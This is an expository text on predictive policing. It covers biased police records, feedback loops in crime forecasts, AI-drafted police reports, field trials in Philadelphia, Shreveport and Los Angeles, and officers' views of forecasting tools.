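An officer can also change a number in a report that is prompt and correctly categorized. In Florida, for example, speeding fines rise in steps. In most counties, a driver pays $135 for going 9 miles per hour over the limit and a higher fine at 10 or more. Officers may choose which speed to charge, and they commonly write down one just below a jump in the fine, according to UCLA Economics' *Racial Bias in Policing*.

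Quartz reported, from an early draft of the research, that more than 30 percent of the Florida Highway Patrol's speeding tickets were for exactly 9 miles per hour over the limit. Drivers' actual speeds should be spread fairly smoothly, so economists can treat the excess of tickets just under the threshold as a count of the times officers did a driver a favor by recording a lower speed. They call this a bunching design.

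In *A Few Bad Apples?*, Goncalves and Mello (2021) used tickets for exactly 9 mph over the limit to compare how officers treated different drivers. According to Gigafact (2021), these made up 34 percent of white drivers' tickets and 25 percent of minority drivers' tickets. Part of that gap could come from where people drive, since patrols in some areas are more lenient with everyone. Goncalves told Quartz that the gap would shrink only slightly if every officer treated minority drivers the way they treat white drivers. Goncalves and Mello also estimated discrimination by individual officers and concluded that 42 percent practiced it. They found that reassigning officers to different locations based on their leniency could reduce the overall disparity.

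An officer with an ordinary idea of good police work might defend each of these favors on the grounds that the driver was polite, the road was empty, and a $135 fine was enough. But the favors distort the data. White drivers got the discount more often, so their tickets understate their speeds more often, and a risk score that used recorded speed as a sign of dangerous driving would rate minority drivers as more dangerous than white drivers who drove just as fast. The tickets also omit every driver whom an officer let off with a warning or never pulled over.

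### People who are missing from stop records

Researchers often use a police department's records of stops to study whether officers treat Black and white people differently after stopping them. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo argue that this comparison can fail badly if officers are also biased about whom they stop, because the records leave out drivers who were never pulled over.

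In a hypothetical city, officers stop 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians on equally strong suspicion and use force on 20 people in each group. They also stop another 100 Black pedestrians for minor offenses, such as jaywalking, that they ignore when white people commit them, and use force on 5. The records now show force in 20 percent of stops of white people and in 25 out of 200, or 12.5 percent, of stops of Black people. Bias caused 100 needless stops and 5 needless uses of force, but it also lowered the recorded rate of force against Black pedestrians, so a researcher might conclude that the police are gentler with them.

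Adjusting for age, time and place does not remove this bias if the records lack whatever made the officer stop one jaywalker and ignore another. The white jaywalkers whom officers ignored are not in the records. Knox and colleagues show that researchers can still calculate a range for the true amount of bias if they assume what share of the minority pedestrians who were stopped would not have been stopped if they had been white. Estimating that share takes information from outside the stop records, such as observers' reports or counts of who was on the street. The 1966 observers largely failed to collect this kind of information.

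### A worked example of the feedback loop

Uneven recording can set off a feedback loop. Suppose two districts, North and South, have 100 incidents each, and police learn of 60 in each district and attend them all. Officers write up 80 percent of these in North but only 50 percent in South, perhaps because complainants in South more often ask them to keep things informal, or because the sergeant there dislikes paperwork. North ends up with 48 records and South with 30, so North appears to have 1.6 times as much crime.

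The department now has ten extra patrols, and each adds two records wherever it goes. The result depends on how the department distributes the patrols.

| Where the ten patrols go | Records in North | Records in South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere yet | 48 | 30 | 1.6 |
| Five to each district | 58 | 40 | 1.45 |
| In proportion to past records | 60.3 | 37.7 | 1.6 |
| All to North | 68 | 30 | 2.3 |

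If the department assigns officers in proportion to past records, the gap neither widens nor closes. It could collect thousands of new records over several years and still get the same wrong ratio of 1.6. If it instead sends all its officers to the district with the most recorded crime, the ratio rises to about 2.3 after one round and 2.9 after two, and the new records appear to confirm the forecast. Software that marks a few small boxes on a map is closer to this second rule.

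The table favors proportional sharing because it assumes a patrol adds two records in either district. If each patrol instead came across 2.5 incidents and officers recorded them at their district's usual rate, a patrol would add 2 records in North and 1.25 in South, and the ratio would rise to about 1.7 even under proportional sharing.

In a 2016 article that brought this problem to wide attention, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published forecasting algorithm of the PredPol type on Oakland's drug crime records. Health surveys suggested that people used drugs at fairly similar rates across the city, but the police records clustered in a few mostly Black and Latino neighborhoods. The algorithm sent simulated patrols to those neighborhoods, and when Lum and Isaac added the extra crimes that such patrols might find, its predictions for the same places rose further. Adensamer and Klausner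 (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, add that the core of this kind of algorithm is little more than a moving average and does not account for the effect of patrols on the data.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves why the loop occurs. It models patrols as draws from an urn of colored balls, with one color for each district. Each day the department draws a ball, puts it back and sends a patrol to the district of that color. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same color. Let p be North's share of the balls, and let n and s be the chances that a patrol finds and records a crime in North and in South. On an average day North gains p × n balls and South gains (1 − p) × s. If n and s are equal, neither district's share tends to grow, and an urn that starts with 48 balls for North and 30 for South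 will probably stay near that ratio. If n is even slightly larger than s, North's share rises until nearly every patrol goes there.

A department can apply their correction without seeing inside the forecasting software. The more likely a patrol was to go to a district, the less the department counts the crime it finds there. In the urn, the department adds a ball for a crime found in North only with probability 1 − p, and for one found in South only with probability p. On average, North then gains p × (1 − p) × n and South gains (1 − p) × p × s. The factor p × (1 − p) appears in both gains and cancels out, so the ratio of North balls to South balls settles at n to s.

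Ensign and colleagues say that this lets the software learn the true crime rate, but it does so only if officers record what they find in the same way everywhere. If officers in North write up 80 percent of incidents and those in South write up 50 percent, the corrected urn will settle at a ratio of 1.6, where the example began. The correction keeps patrols from making the original error worse but doesn't remove it, so someone still has to find out why officers in South write up a smaller share.

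Both studies use simulation or mathematics, and neither observed a loop in a working department. The loop's strength in practice probably depends on the type of crime. Patrols find drug offenses by looking for them, so almost every record of one depends on where officers went. But residents report most of the burglaries and car thefts in police files. If each of the ten patrols in the example added only a tenth of a record, sending them all to North would raise the ratio from 1.60 to 1.63. Ensign and colleagues found that reports from residents weaken the loop but do not remove it. That supports the choice in Los Angeles to leave arrests out of PredPol, though an officer still decides whether to write up a resident's report. Patrols may also prevent some crimes, which would lower the count in the places they visit.

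### When biased decisions carry over and when they reverse

Lum and Isaac's article fits the saying "bias in, bias out". Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that the saying is true for some uses of police data and that the opposite is true for others.

The model concerns searches of people whom police have already stopped. The officer sees details that the form will record, such as age, sex, race, place and time, and others that it won't, such as how the person behaves. He estimates the chance that the person is carrying contraband and searches if that chance reaches a threshold, c. An officer who is biased against African Americans searches them at a lower threshold, c − τ, where τ (tau) is the strength of the bias. The data scientist gets the forms, which show whether someone had contraband only if the officer searched that person.

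In a made-up example, 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians look alike on the police form. In each group, 20 people act nervously and half of them carry contraband. The other 80 act normally and 5 percent of them carry it, so the true rate is 14 percent in both groups. Officers search every Black pedestrian but only the nervous white ones. A data scientist then trains an algorithm on the search results, and its predictions depend on which outcome she chooses to predict.

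| What the algorithm predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, learned only from people whom officers searched | 50% | 14% |
| Whether an officer will search | 20% | 100% |
| Whether an officer will search and find contraband, with everyone else counted as clean | 10% | 14% |

In the top row, the algorithm rates the white pedestrians as far riskier than the Black ones. Officers searched only the white pedestrians who seemed suspicious, so the data overstates the rate of guilt among white people. They searched Black pedestrians indiscriminately, so the data shows that group's true rate. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and they prove that under this method, the more biased the officers are, the lower the predicted risk for African Americans will be. In the other two rows, the officers' bias carries over into the predictions and grows as the officers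 become more biased.

They tested the argument on New York City's records of pedestrian stops from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They split the searches into two parts and used one to estimate how likely each person was to carry contraband, given the form and the officer's stated reason for the stop. In the other part, they treated people whose estimated likelihood fell below a threshold as if they had not been searched, and they varied the threshold by race. This gave them a series of data sets with known amounts of bias, and they trained new algorithms on each without the officer's reason. As the bias increased, the algorithm placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half when it learned only from searched people, and more when it predicted the search itself or a successful search.

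The result depends on assumptions that police data often breaks. It assumes that outcomes are recorded accurately, with no officers planting or ignoring evidence, but the Florida speeding tickets show that officers do adjust recorded outcomes, and do so unequally. The simulation starts with people police had already stopped, so it does not address the bias that worried Knox and colleagues. Rambachan and Roth also show that if the law forbids the algorithm to use race, the effect can go in either direction, unless the remaining data reveals race anyway. "Favorable" does not mean accurate. In the example, the algorithm is right about Black pedestrians and badly wrong about white ones.

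Most of these systems resemble the lower two rows of the table. A crime map can't show an incident that nobody wrote up, so a block with no records looks like a block with no crime, just as an unsearched pedestrian counts as clean. Operation LASER, which assigned points for police contact, came close to predicting the officer's decision itself. "Bias in, bias out" is a sound working assumption for these systems, but a poor one for a tool that estimates the chance of finding contraband from past searches alone. A data scientist can tell the two kinds apart by checking what happens in the data when an officer does nothing.

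### Reports drafted by software

An officer's written account is often the only place where an analyst could find out why she acted as she did, and it frequently has little detail. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General examined 107 reports that police supervisors had rejected between 2021 and 2025. In 66 of them, the narrative was blank or too short, or other required information was missing, yet the department's records software, Mark43, had accepted all 66. In 13 cases the supervisor gave no reason for the rejection, so the officer wasn't told what to fix.

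Software that drafts narratives from body-camera audio would eliminate blank narratives. It might also capture details officers tend to leave out, such as the exact words of a request to search a car, or a complainant's remark that she doesn't want anyone arrested. That remark would be very useful to an analyst who wanted to know why South writes up fewer incidents than North.

The officer still has to add any reasons she did not say aloud, and a fluent draft does little to prompt her. If she wrote the report from scratch, she would at least have to decide what mattered. The draft may also influence her memory. If she reads that the man "raised his voice", she may keep the phrase even though she had thought he was frightened, not angry.

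Software that drafts police reports can also add things that never happened. When police in Heber City, Utah, were testing such tools, one draft said an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because a Disney film was playing in the background. An officer would notice that mistake, but at the end of a shift could much more easily miss a sentence that attributes one person's words to someone else.

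Drafting software may also raise w, the chance that an officer writes an incident up at all. If drafting becomes quick, officers may write reports on quarrels that they used to settle by talking. Suppose that officers in South get the software and begin to write up 80 percent of incidents instead of 50. Recorded crime there would rise from 30 to 48, an increase of 60 percent, even if the number of incidents stayed the same. A forecast would then send more patrols to South just after the software arrived. The evidence that drafting tools save time is mixed, as the Anchorage trial suggested, so the effect may be small. An analyst should still note when each district began using them.

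What a department keeps determines whether anyone can later separate the officer's account from the software's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not save its original drafts. California has since passed a law requiring police to disclose AI use in a report and to keep the first draft. Where both the first draft and the final report exist, an analyst can compare them to see what officers removed or corrected and which reasons they added in their own words.

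## Field trials of crime forecasts on patrol

A crime forecast can reduce crime only if officers act on it. Patrol officers answer calls for much of a shift, and between calls they usually decide for themselves where to drive. The result of a field trial therefore depends on the forecast, on whether officers go to the areas it identifies, and on whether their presence there reduces crime.

### The Philadelphia experiment

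From June 2015 to January 2016, police in Philadelphia tested crime forecasts from a program named HunchLab. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, compared ordinary patrol with three ways of using the forecasts in 20 police districts. Five control districts patrolled as usual, without access to the software. In five "awareness" districts, supervisors told officers at roll call which places the software had picked and asked them to pay attention to those places when they could. Five "marked car" districts did this too, and assigned one marked police car to those places. Its officers, usually two, did not have to answer ordinary calls but could back up a colleague who asked for help. Five "unmarked car" districts did the same with an unmarked car, often with officers in plain clothes.

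The researchers ranked the districts by a mix of crime, income and racial makeup, divided the ranking into five groups of four, and randomly gave each district in a group a different condition, so the busiest districts could not all get the same one. The experiment covered burglary, vehicle theft and theft from vehicles between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. for three months in the summer. After a break and a new random draw, it covered violent crime between 6 p.m. and 2 a.m. for another three months.

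HunchLab combined data on past and recent crimes with census figures and the locations of features such as schools and bus stops. It estimated how many crimes to expect during the coming shift in each 500-by-500-foot square, an area slightly larger than a city block, and picked the top three squares in each district.

Two compromises made the forecasts less accurate. The software had to pick exactly three squares in every district, no matter how busy the district was. The designers also added some randomness to the choice, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring. Since many Philadelphia streets are one-way, officers could not stay inside a single block, so the researchers counted crimes in the chosen squares and in all the squares touching them.

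| Condition | Property crime compared with control | 95% interval | Violent crime compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 11% higher | 57% lower to 175% higher | 56% higher |
| Marked car | 31% lower | 73% lower to 78% higher | 24% higher |
| Unmarked car | 13% higher | 57% lower to 184% higher | 4% higher |

Only the marked cars seemed to help, and only with property crime. The confidence interval is so wide that they could have prevented most of it or made it worse. The paper reports a p-value of 0.208, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05. That value is labeled two-tailed but matches the interval only if it is one-tailed, so the evidence is weaker than the label suggests. Property crime was also about 40 percent lower in the eight hours after the marked cars left, but that result was not statistically significant either.

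The percentages look large because there were few crimes. Across all five control districts, the squares and their surroundings had 68 property crimes in 90 days and 24 violent crimes in 92 days. If marked cars cut property crime by 31 percent, they prevented roughly 20 crimes in about 450 car shifts. The 56 percent rise in violent crime in awareness districts would be about 13 crimes. Ratcliffe and colleagues know of no theory that would explain the rise.

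CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalog of evidence on crime programs, rates the approach "No Effects" based on this one study. It would be more accurate to call the result inconclusive.

Philadelphia's patrol cars had no location trackers at the time, so nobody knows exactly how long officers spent in the squares. Researchers rode in the assigned cars on 101 shifts and noted every 15 minutes what the officers were doing. At least half of the observed cars were in their assigned areas for only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift. Sometimes a car broke down, or its officers made an arrest and the district had nobody to replace them. Officers without an observer may have spent even less time there. Nobody rode along in the awareness districts, so it is possible that officers there hardly changed where they went.

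### What officers thought of the squares

The observers also wrote field notes on what officers said about the experiment, 79 sets from the property crime phase and 22 from the violent crime phase. Two researchers read all the notes and separately marked passages by theme. They compared their choices, tested the resulting list of themes on ten sets of notes and then on ten more picked at random, and settled on 14. Each then coded the remaining 81 sets. Using two readers made it less likely that one person's expectations shaped the findings. Ratcliffe and colleagues quote officers but do not count how many held each opinion.

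Many officers complained that the squares were in the wrong places. One said that a place had been a square, two days later it wasn't, and then a homicide happened there. Two others said that a homicide had happened a block outside their square and that the software didn't send them to the area afterwards. They expected more shootings nearby, which was reasonable because retaliatory shootings do happen in nearby blocks soon after the first. The same officers said they had patrolled another square three nights in a row without a violent crime.

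Some of these misses may not have been the software's fault. HunchLab could use crimes from the previous few days, but the limit of three squares and the added randomness could each have kept a sensible square off the map. A crime one block outside a square might also have fallen inside the larger area that the researchers analyzed. Still, officers judged the forecast by the squares they saw, which reflected the experiment's design as well as the software's predictions.

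Officers also complained that nobody had asked them what they knew. Some wanted to help choose the squares, and one wanted people who had worked on the street to replace the software. A supervisor invited the researchers to look at his district's crime maps to see where crime "really happens", although the maps and the forecast used the same police data. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that officers accepted the maps because a map shows what has happened and leaves the officer to interpret it. The forecast replaced that judgment with a chosen square, and so seemed to dismiss their craft.

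The officers who wanted to choose the squares may have been right that they could do better, but the experiment did not test this. A department could test it with little effort by having officers mark three squares before each shift and later comparing their picks with the software's.

The duty to stay in the squares also kept officers from helping colleagues, because many did not understand early on that they could back up an officer who asked for assistance. One observer described two officers who got angrier with each call they thought they had to ignore. The department had added no officers for the experiment, so each car assigned to the squares left one fewer to answer calls. An officer with ten calls waiting made clear to a researcher that he did not intend to patrol the squares.

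The officer used his discretion, much as Lipsky describes. The department wanted him to patrol the squares and answer calls, and he did not have time for both, so he answered a call. A researcher measuring compliance would record that he ignored the forecast, though the person waiting for a patrol car would think he made the right choice.

Other officers found the squares useful, though usually for reasons other than catching offenders. One who had worked in her district for years was surprised to find herself on streets she had never patrolled. Some said they talked to residents much more than usual when they patrolled the same few blocks, and that residents told them useful things about recent crimes. Patrolling a quiet square gave officers time to build up the local knowledge that Bittner thought they had lost when they began patrolling in cars.

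It also gave officers time to create records. One evening in the violent crime phase, officers told a woman who was asking for money outside a store to move along, and took her details for a pedestrian stop form. If the car had been answering calls elsewhere, the form would probably not exist. HunchLab's inputs were crimes, so this stop would not have affected its next forecast, but a system like Operation LASER, which counted police contacts, could have used it.

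### Too few crimes to measure

Philadelphia police paused the experiment between its two phases to prepare for a visit by Pope Francis. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, calculated whether a longer trial or a different design would have given a clearer answer.

In the three squares alone, a property crime occurred on 3.3 percent of days in the control districts and 1.3 percent in the marked car districts. The second rate is 60 percent lower, but each condition covered five districts for 90 days, so the difference is between about 15 days with a crime in the control districts and 6 in the marked car districts.

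A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect that exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. The table shows the power of several designs to detect a 60 percent drop.

| Design | Power |
|---|---|
| Five control and five marked car districts, 90 days | 14% |
| Twice as long | 14% |
| Marked cars in 15 districts | 24% |
| 23 control and 23 marked car districts | 32% |
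| Areas 5 times as large | 36% |
| Areas 10 times as large | 63% |
| Areas 15 times as large | 85% |

Running the trial for longer barely helps, probably because different days in the same district yield much the same information. Only much larger areas reach the target, and that calculation assumes that patrols would still cut crime by 60 percent in an area 15 times as large, which one car could hardly do. Larger areas would also put more residents under closer police attention, a drawback that Taylor and Ratcliffe say departments would have to weigh.

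The researchers found one more hint that marked cars worked. Across the marked car districts, property crime during the trial fell below the range they expected from two and a half years of data. This did not happen under any other condition. But the dip began before the patrols did, perhaps because of how they smoothed the data, and they do not treat it as proof. They have since archived the data as *Policing Predicted Crime Areas* (Ratcliffe and Taylor, 2025), so others may be able to try different assumptions.

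### Shreveport, where each commander ran a different program

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran an earlier trial in 2012, and the research organization RAND evaluated it. The trial lasted 29 weeks and covered six districts, three with forecasts and three without. Police analysts estimated the chance of a property crime in each 400-by-400-foot square over the coming month. They based the estimates on recent crimes, disorder calls, vandalism, juvenile arrests and whether people on probation or parole lived there. Officers on overtime then worked in the squares with the highest estimated risk.

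Shreveport's control districts also used overtime to fight property crime, but sent officers to places where crimes had recently clustered. The trial therefore compared forecasts with hotspot policing, which already works fairly well, rather than with ordinary patrol, as Philadelphia's did. This is a harder test, but closer to the choice a department with crime maps faces.

The analysts delivered the forecasts as planned. The police were supposed to meet monthly to agree on what officers should do in the squares, but they never did, and the two commanders involved made up their own programs.

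| | Districts A and B (one commander) | District C (another commander) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Two, with two officers each | Two, with one officer each |
| Ordinary calls | Did not answer them | Answered them |
| Focus | People with serious records, and questions about property crime | Drugs and truancy |
| Officer hours | 4,062 | 1,172 |

In Districts A and B, officers stopped people for minor violations, such as walking in the road where there was a sidewalk. They thought people did this while looking for houses and cars to steal from. Officers arrested those with serious records where they could. They gave others a polite warning and asked what they knew about thefts nearby, deliberately using their discretion over minor offenses to get information.

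Officers worked about 1,200 hours a month on the program from June to August and about 400 a month after that. Illness and leave were the main causes of the drop in Districts A and B. In District C, officers could get overtime they liked better, and few of the available cars had air conditioning. Some came to see driving to another square to ask questions as a waste of time because it produced few arrests. Officers in Districts A and B were more willing to do it, partly because their commander judged them by the quality of their arrests rather than the number.

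Property crimes fell by about 40 per forecast district and about 24 per control district compared with the same months of the previous year. The difference was not statistically significant. RAND calculated that the trial could have detected only a drop of about 30 percent or more.

In the first four months, crime in Districts A and B fell about 35 percent relative to their control districts, a statistically significant drop. The drop did not closely follow the hours officers put into the program. It was largest in September, when those hours had already fallen by more than half. In November and December, crime rose relative to the control districts, which had greatly increased their own operations against holiday thefts. The early drop may have been a delayed effect of the summer's work, or chance, and two districts are too few to tell which.

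The forecasts may also have added little to what officers knew. The squares hardly changed from month to month, and RAND's researchers watched officers look at new maps and say they already knew those places. From the third month, analysts added the locations of recent stops and police operations, which officers found more useful. The maps then showed where officers had been as well as where crime was likely, so they could have started a feedback loop. In Districts A and B, commanders and analysts tried to avoid sending officers back to places they had just patrolled, which would have weakened any such loop. The risk in District C came from officers looking for truants, because any juvenile arrests they made would have raised the forecast for the same squares.

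### Studies of PredPol

The best-known positive result comes from *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), in which Mohler, Short and colleagues tested the forecasting model behind PredPol in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department and two police divisions in Kent, England. Some of the researchers had ties to the company.

The model comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock raises the chance of another. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, gives the formula for the risk in a box at a given time:

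risk = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

Here μ (mu) is the box's long-term crime rate. Each past crime adds some risk, which fades at a speed set by ω (omega), and θ (theta) is the number of further crimes that one crime is expected to set off. If ω were 0.1 per day, the added risk would halve about every seven days. This version counts only crimes inside the box, so a shooting across the street, in the next box, would not raise the estimate. Misses like this annoyed officers in Philadelphia.

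In Los Angeles, the researchers randomly chose which days officers would get boxes from the model and which days from crime analysts. According to CrimeSolutions, patrols using the model's boxes reduced burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles by 7.4 percent for every 1,000 minutes of patrol, compared with patrols using the analysts' boxes. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* reports that this came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week at average patrol levels.

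Unlike the Philadelphia trial, this trial measured how long officers spent in the boxes. It randomized whether officers got the model's boxes or the analysts' boxes, but not how many minutes they spent there. Officers have more free time to visit the boxes on quiet days, so some of the link between patrol minutes and low crime may come from the quiet days rather than the patrols. Comparing the model's days with the analysts' days removes part of this problem, but only if quiet days affected both equally.

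*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* uses arrest data from the Los Angeles experiments and finds no significant differences in the proportion of arrests by racial and ethnic group between patrols directed by software and those directed by analysts. This suggests that switching to software did not make arrests more biased, but it does not show that arrests were fair under either, since the analysts' choices could have had the same bias.

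Jabri studied arrests and crime in a large American jurisdiction that she agreed not to name, using a change in the software in place of a randomized trial. PredPol marked 24 boxes per district each shift, and officers were to visit them in their free time between calls. In November 2019 the department added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used to place the daytime boxes, which moved some of the boxes. The software kept computing the old boxes but no longer showed them to officers. These hidden boxes had a similar estimated risk to the boxes officers had seen before the change, so Jabri could compare the two.

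Showing a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes, from an average of about 9. Crime also fell in the surrounding boxes, so it did not seem to have moved nearby. Most of the boxes that officers saw date from before the change and most of the hidden ones from the following winter, so the result relies on the study's statistical adjustments for season and district.

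The results for arrests are less encouraging. When officers were told to patrol the boxes, arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell in the boxes and the area around them, but arrests of Black people did not. Traffic incidents and arrests of Black drivers also appeared to rise. Officers have wide discretion over traffic stops, so one would expect more patrol to have an effect there. The Los Angeles study compared two sets of patrolled boxes, while Jabri compared patrolled boxes with unpatrolled ones, so both findings can be right.

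Jabri's study also shows part of a feedback loop in a working department. Reports of shots fired, one of the inputs to the forecast, roughly doubled from a very low level in boxes that officers were told to visit. Burglaries, thefts and assaults, which made up most of the other inputs, fell by a larger number. For this mix of crimes, patrol probably made a box look safer in the data and less likely to be selected again, the reverse of the loop that critics fear. For a forecast of drug offenses or traffic violations, patrol would probably have the opposite effect.

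The department did not track its cars, so Jabri could not check whether officers went to the boxes. She takes the rise in reports of shots fired as evidence that they did. This is reasonable evidence, but it does not show how long they stayed. The estimated effect is surprisingly large for visits between calls, since dedicated cars in Philadelphia had a similar estimated effect.

### Why a trial may find nothing

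A trial that finds no effect may have had a poor forecast, too few crimes, or officers who did not follow the plan. Everything may also have gone as planned without the patrols deterring anyone. A department can tell these explanations apart if it collects the right data.

| Explanation | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| The forecast was poor | In control districts, the marked squares contain no larger a share of crime than of land |
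| Crimes were too rare | The squares contain a larger share of crime, but too few crimes for the trial to detect a plausible drop |
| Officers did not go | Police cars spent about as much time in the squares in control districts as in the others |
| Patrols did not deter crime | Officers spent far more time in the squares, crimes were common enough to measure, and the number did not fall |

Researchers have to check the forecast's accuracy in control districts, because patrols may prevent the predicted crimes in the other districts. In Philadelphia's control districts, the forecast squares and their surroundings covered 7 percent of the land and had 14 percent of property crimes. Even with the limits on it, the forecast was about twice as good as choosing places at random. The trial's unclear result is therefore more likely due to rare crimes and partial compliance than to a poor forecast.

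These two problems make each other worse. Suppose that keeping a car in the squares for a whole shift would reduce crime by 30 percent, and that the effect is proportional to time. If officers spend only 40 percent of the shift there, the expected reduction is 12 percent. The data a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting the smaller effect would take about six times as much data (1 / 0.4² = 6.25).

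Location trackers in patrol cars would show how much time officers spent in the squares. The trackers have to cover the control districts as well, since officers there drive through the same kinds of places on their own initiative. It would be a mistake to compare squares that got a lot of patrol with squares that got little, because officers leave the squares when the district is busy. The busiest nights would then have the least patrol and the most crime, and patrol would look more effective than it is. A fairer estimate compares districts by the condition that chance gave them:

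effect of an hour = difference in crimes between the two groups / difference in patrol hours in the squares

If forecast districts had 0.2 fewer crimes a week and 20 more patrol hours in the squares, each hour prevented about 0.01 crimes. This estimate is valid only if the forecast affected crime through patrol hours alone. It would fail in a place like Shreveport, where officers in the same kind of square did different things. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the Shreveport trial, lists its evaluators' recommendations that future trials give both groups the same tactics and level of effort, and check how officers carry out the plan.

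A tracker cannot show why an officer left a square. She may have gone to help a colleague, followed up a tip from a resident, or parked somewhere quiet to finish her reports. Dispatch records would identify most of the calls for help, and officers could enter a short code when they leave to explain some of the other departures. If a department treated every departure as disobedience, its officers would learn to stay put when a colleague needs them.

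## Fieldwork and interviews on why officers distrust the systems

Researchers usually have to ride with an officer or interview her to find out why she left a forecast square. The Philadelphia officers who complained about misplaced squares were taking part in an experiment, but other researchers have gone into departments that were using such systems, or preparing to, in their ordinary work.

### Who took part

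For *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), Brayne spent two and a half years studying the Los Angeles Police Department. She interviewed and observed 75 people, went back to 31 of them at least once, rode with patrol officers and sat with analysts. Some divisions began using forecasting software during the study, so she could watch the change.

In *Bonus Episode 7* (2021) of Probable Causation, a podcast about law, economics and crime, she described how she gained access to the department. She started with a captain, expecting permission to pass down the ranks, and spent six weeks getting refusals and unanswered emails. She also said officers were keen to share their complaints about the new tools. Their eagerness may make the department look more discontented than it was, though on ride-alongs she could compare what officers said with what they did.

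*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) compares a large urban police department with a mid-sized criminal court, where staff had scores estimating whether a defendant would reoffend or miss a court date. Brayne had done long fieldwork with police, and Christin in courts.

Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The ‘uberization of policing’*, interviewed 40 members of four British police organizations in 2017 and 2019, while those organizations were designing and trying out forecasts. Senior officers gave the researchers access, and participants referred them to others. The 40 included patrol officers, detectives, analysts, software developers and people writing policy for the new tools. The interviews are better evidence of participants' opinions than of what officers do on patrol.

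Marciniak's *Algorithmic policing* (2022), which shares its main title with Jabri's study, reports 2018 interviews with seven people in a mid-sized English force that scored every suspect and convicted offender in its database. The manager responsible for getting officers to use the scores supplied the interviewees' names, and most were "power users" who liked the software. Their complaints probably carry more weight than a reluctant user's would, but their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what the rest of the force thought.

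*Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2020) is based on three years of field research on crime forecasts in Germany and Switzerland. *Negotiating digital traces* (Gundhus, Skjevrak and Wathne, 2025) examines how officers in two Norwegian police districts used recorded data.

The complaints in these studies fall into five kinds, and they call for different remedies.

| Complaint | Who reports it | Would better knowledge of street work remove it? |
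|---|---|---|
| The data is wrong | Sandhu and Fussey; Marciniak | Partly: it would expose errors, but someone still has to correct them |
| The advice is obvious or late | Brayne; Sandhu and Fussey; Marciniak | Largely |
| The method is hidden | Little direct evidence from patrol officers | Partly, by showing what kind of explanation officers can use |
| The system watches officers | Brayne; Brayne and Christin | No: it depends on what managers do with the records |
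| The officer takes the blame | Marciniak | Only a little, by keeping lists to a length officers can handle |

### Data that officers know is wrong

Officers know a lot about the faults in police data because they produce it. One British officer who had worked in data analysis told Sandhu and Fussey that the data reflects how police categorize crime rather than what crime occurs. Another said that the force stopped and searched young Black men disproportionately, so a forecast built on those searches would direct police toward young Black men. A third described this feedback loop as "hotspots get hotter."

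These officers spoke after Lum and Isaac's article on Oakland had made the criticism famous, and some may have been repeating it. The English force offers an example from daily use. Its software calculated a score for each person as follows:

score = risk of reoffending × the sum of harm values for the person's offenses

The first factor came from a decision tree, a series of branching questions about how often and how recently someone had offended. For the second, the developers gave each type of crime a value, such as 100 for murder and 40 for burglary, and added up the values over the person's criminal career. To limit bias, they meant to count only offenses that had led to a conviction or were still pending in court.

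A chief inspector told Marciniak about a woman who appeared on the force's most wanted list. Police had arrested her along with more than 20 other people in a murder inquiry and never charged her, but the arrest raised her score. If her record had otherwise held one burglary, the arrest would have raised her harm total from 40 to 140 and made her score three and a half times as high, even if the first factor had stayed the same. The chief inspector's team found the mistake by opening the files, and took her off the list. An offender manager, an officer who supervises people with convictions, said that a single tick box separated suspects from witnesses in the records. A wrong tick did little harm in a paper file, but it could make someone a priority in the new system.

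Errors of this kind may be common elsewhere. *Examining the Validity of Traffic Stop Data* (Chanin and Welsh, 2020) found an error rate of 19 percent in traffic stop records that San Diego officers submitted in 2014 and 2015.

An analyst who had watched officers fill in these forms would know which boxes to distrust, but that would not be enough to repair the data. One analyst told Sandhu and Fussey that the best response to racially biased records might be to throw the old ones out, but that police organizations were too fond of hoarding data to do it. Others proposed a second algorithm to correct the first. Such corrections are well established in data science, but the British forces had not used them.

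### Advice that is obvious or late

Most patrol officers in Los Angeles told Brayne some version of what one sergeant said on a ride-along: "I already know where the crime's at." In Britain, the head of a digital policing unit said that software had predicted shoplifting in shopping malls, and added, "Well, no shit!" A British detective inspector who had tried a tool for domestic violence found that it flagged the people and places she already expected from their recent history.

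Some officers felt insulted by the systems. A specialist in domestic violence felt disrespected by the idea that a machine would replace his knowledge of local families. Brayne thinks part of the hostility in Los Angeles came from fear of deskilling, the loss of skill and standing when software takes over work that used to need experience.

Officers who make both this complaint and the one about bad data cast doubt on their own knowledge. If the forecast only repeats what they know, and it comes from records their own habits have skewed, their knowledge may be skewed in the same way. Agreement between an officer and a forecast is weak evidence that either is right, because both draw on the same patrols.

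The English scores could also come too late. A detective chief inspector described a woman who began receiving threatening things through the post. Then notices appeared saying she would be killed, someone left animals, and finally someone stabbed her. The software gave no clear warning because events moved fast and the records held nothing earlier to raise a score. An officer who had taken her first complaint might have worried long before.

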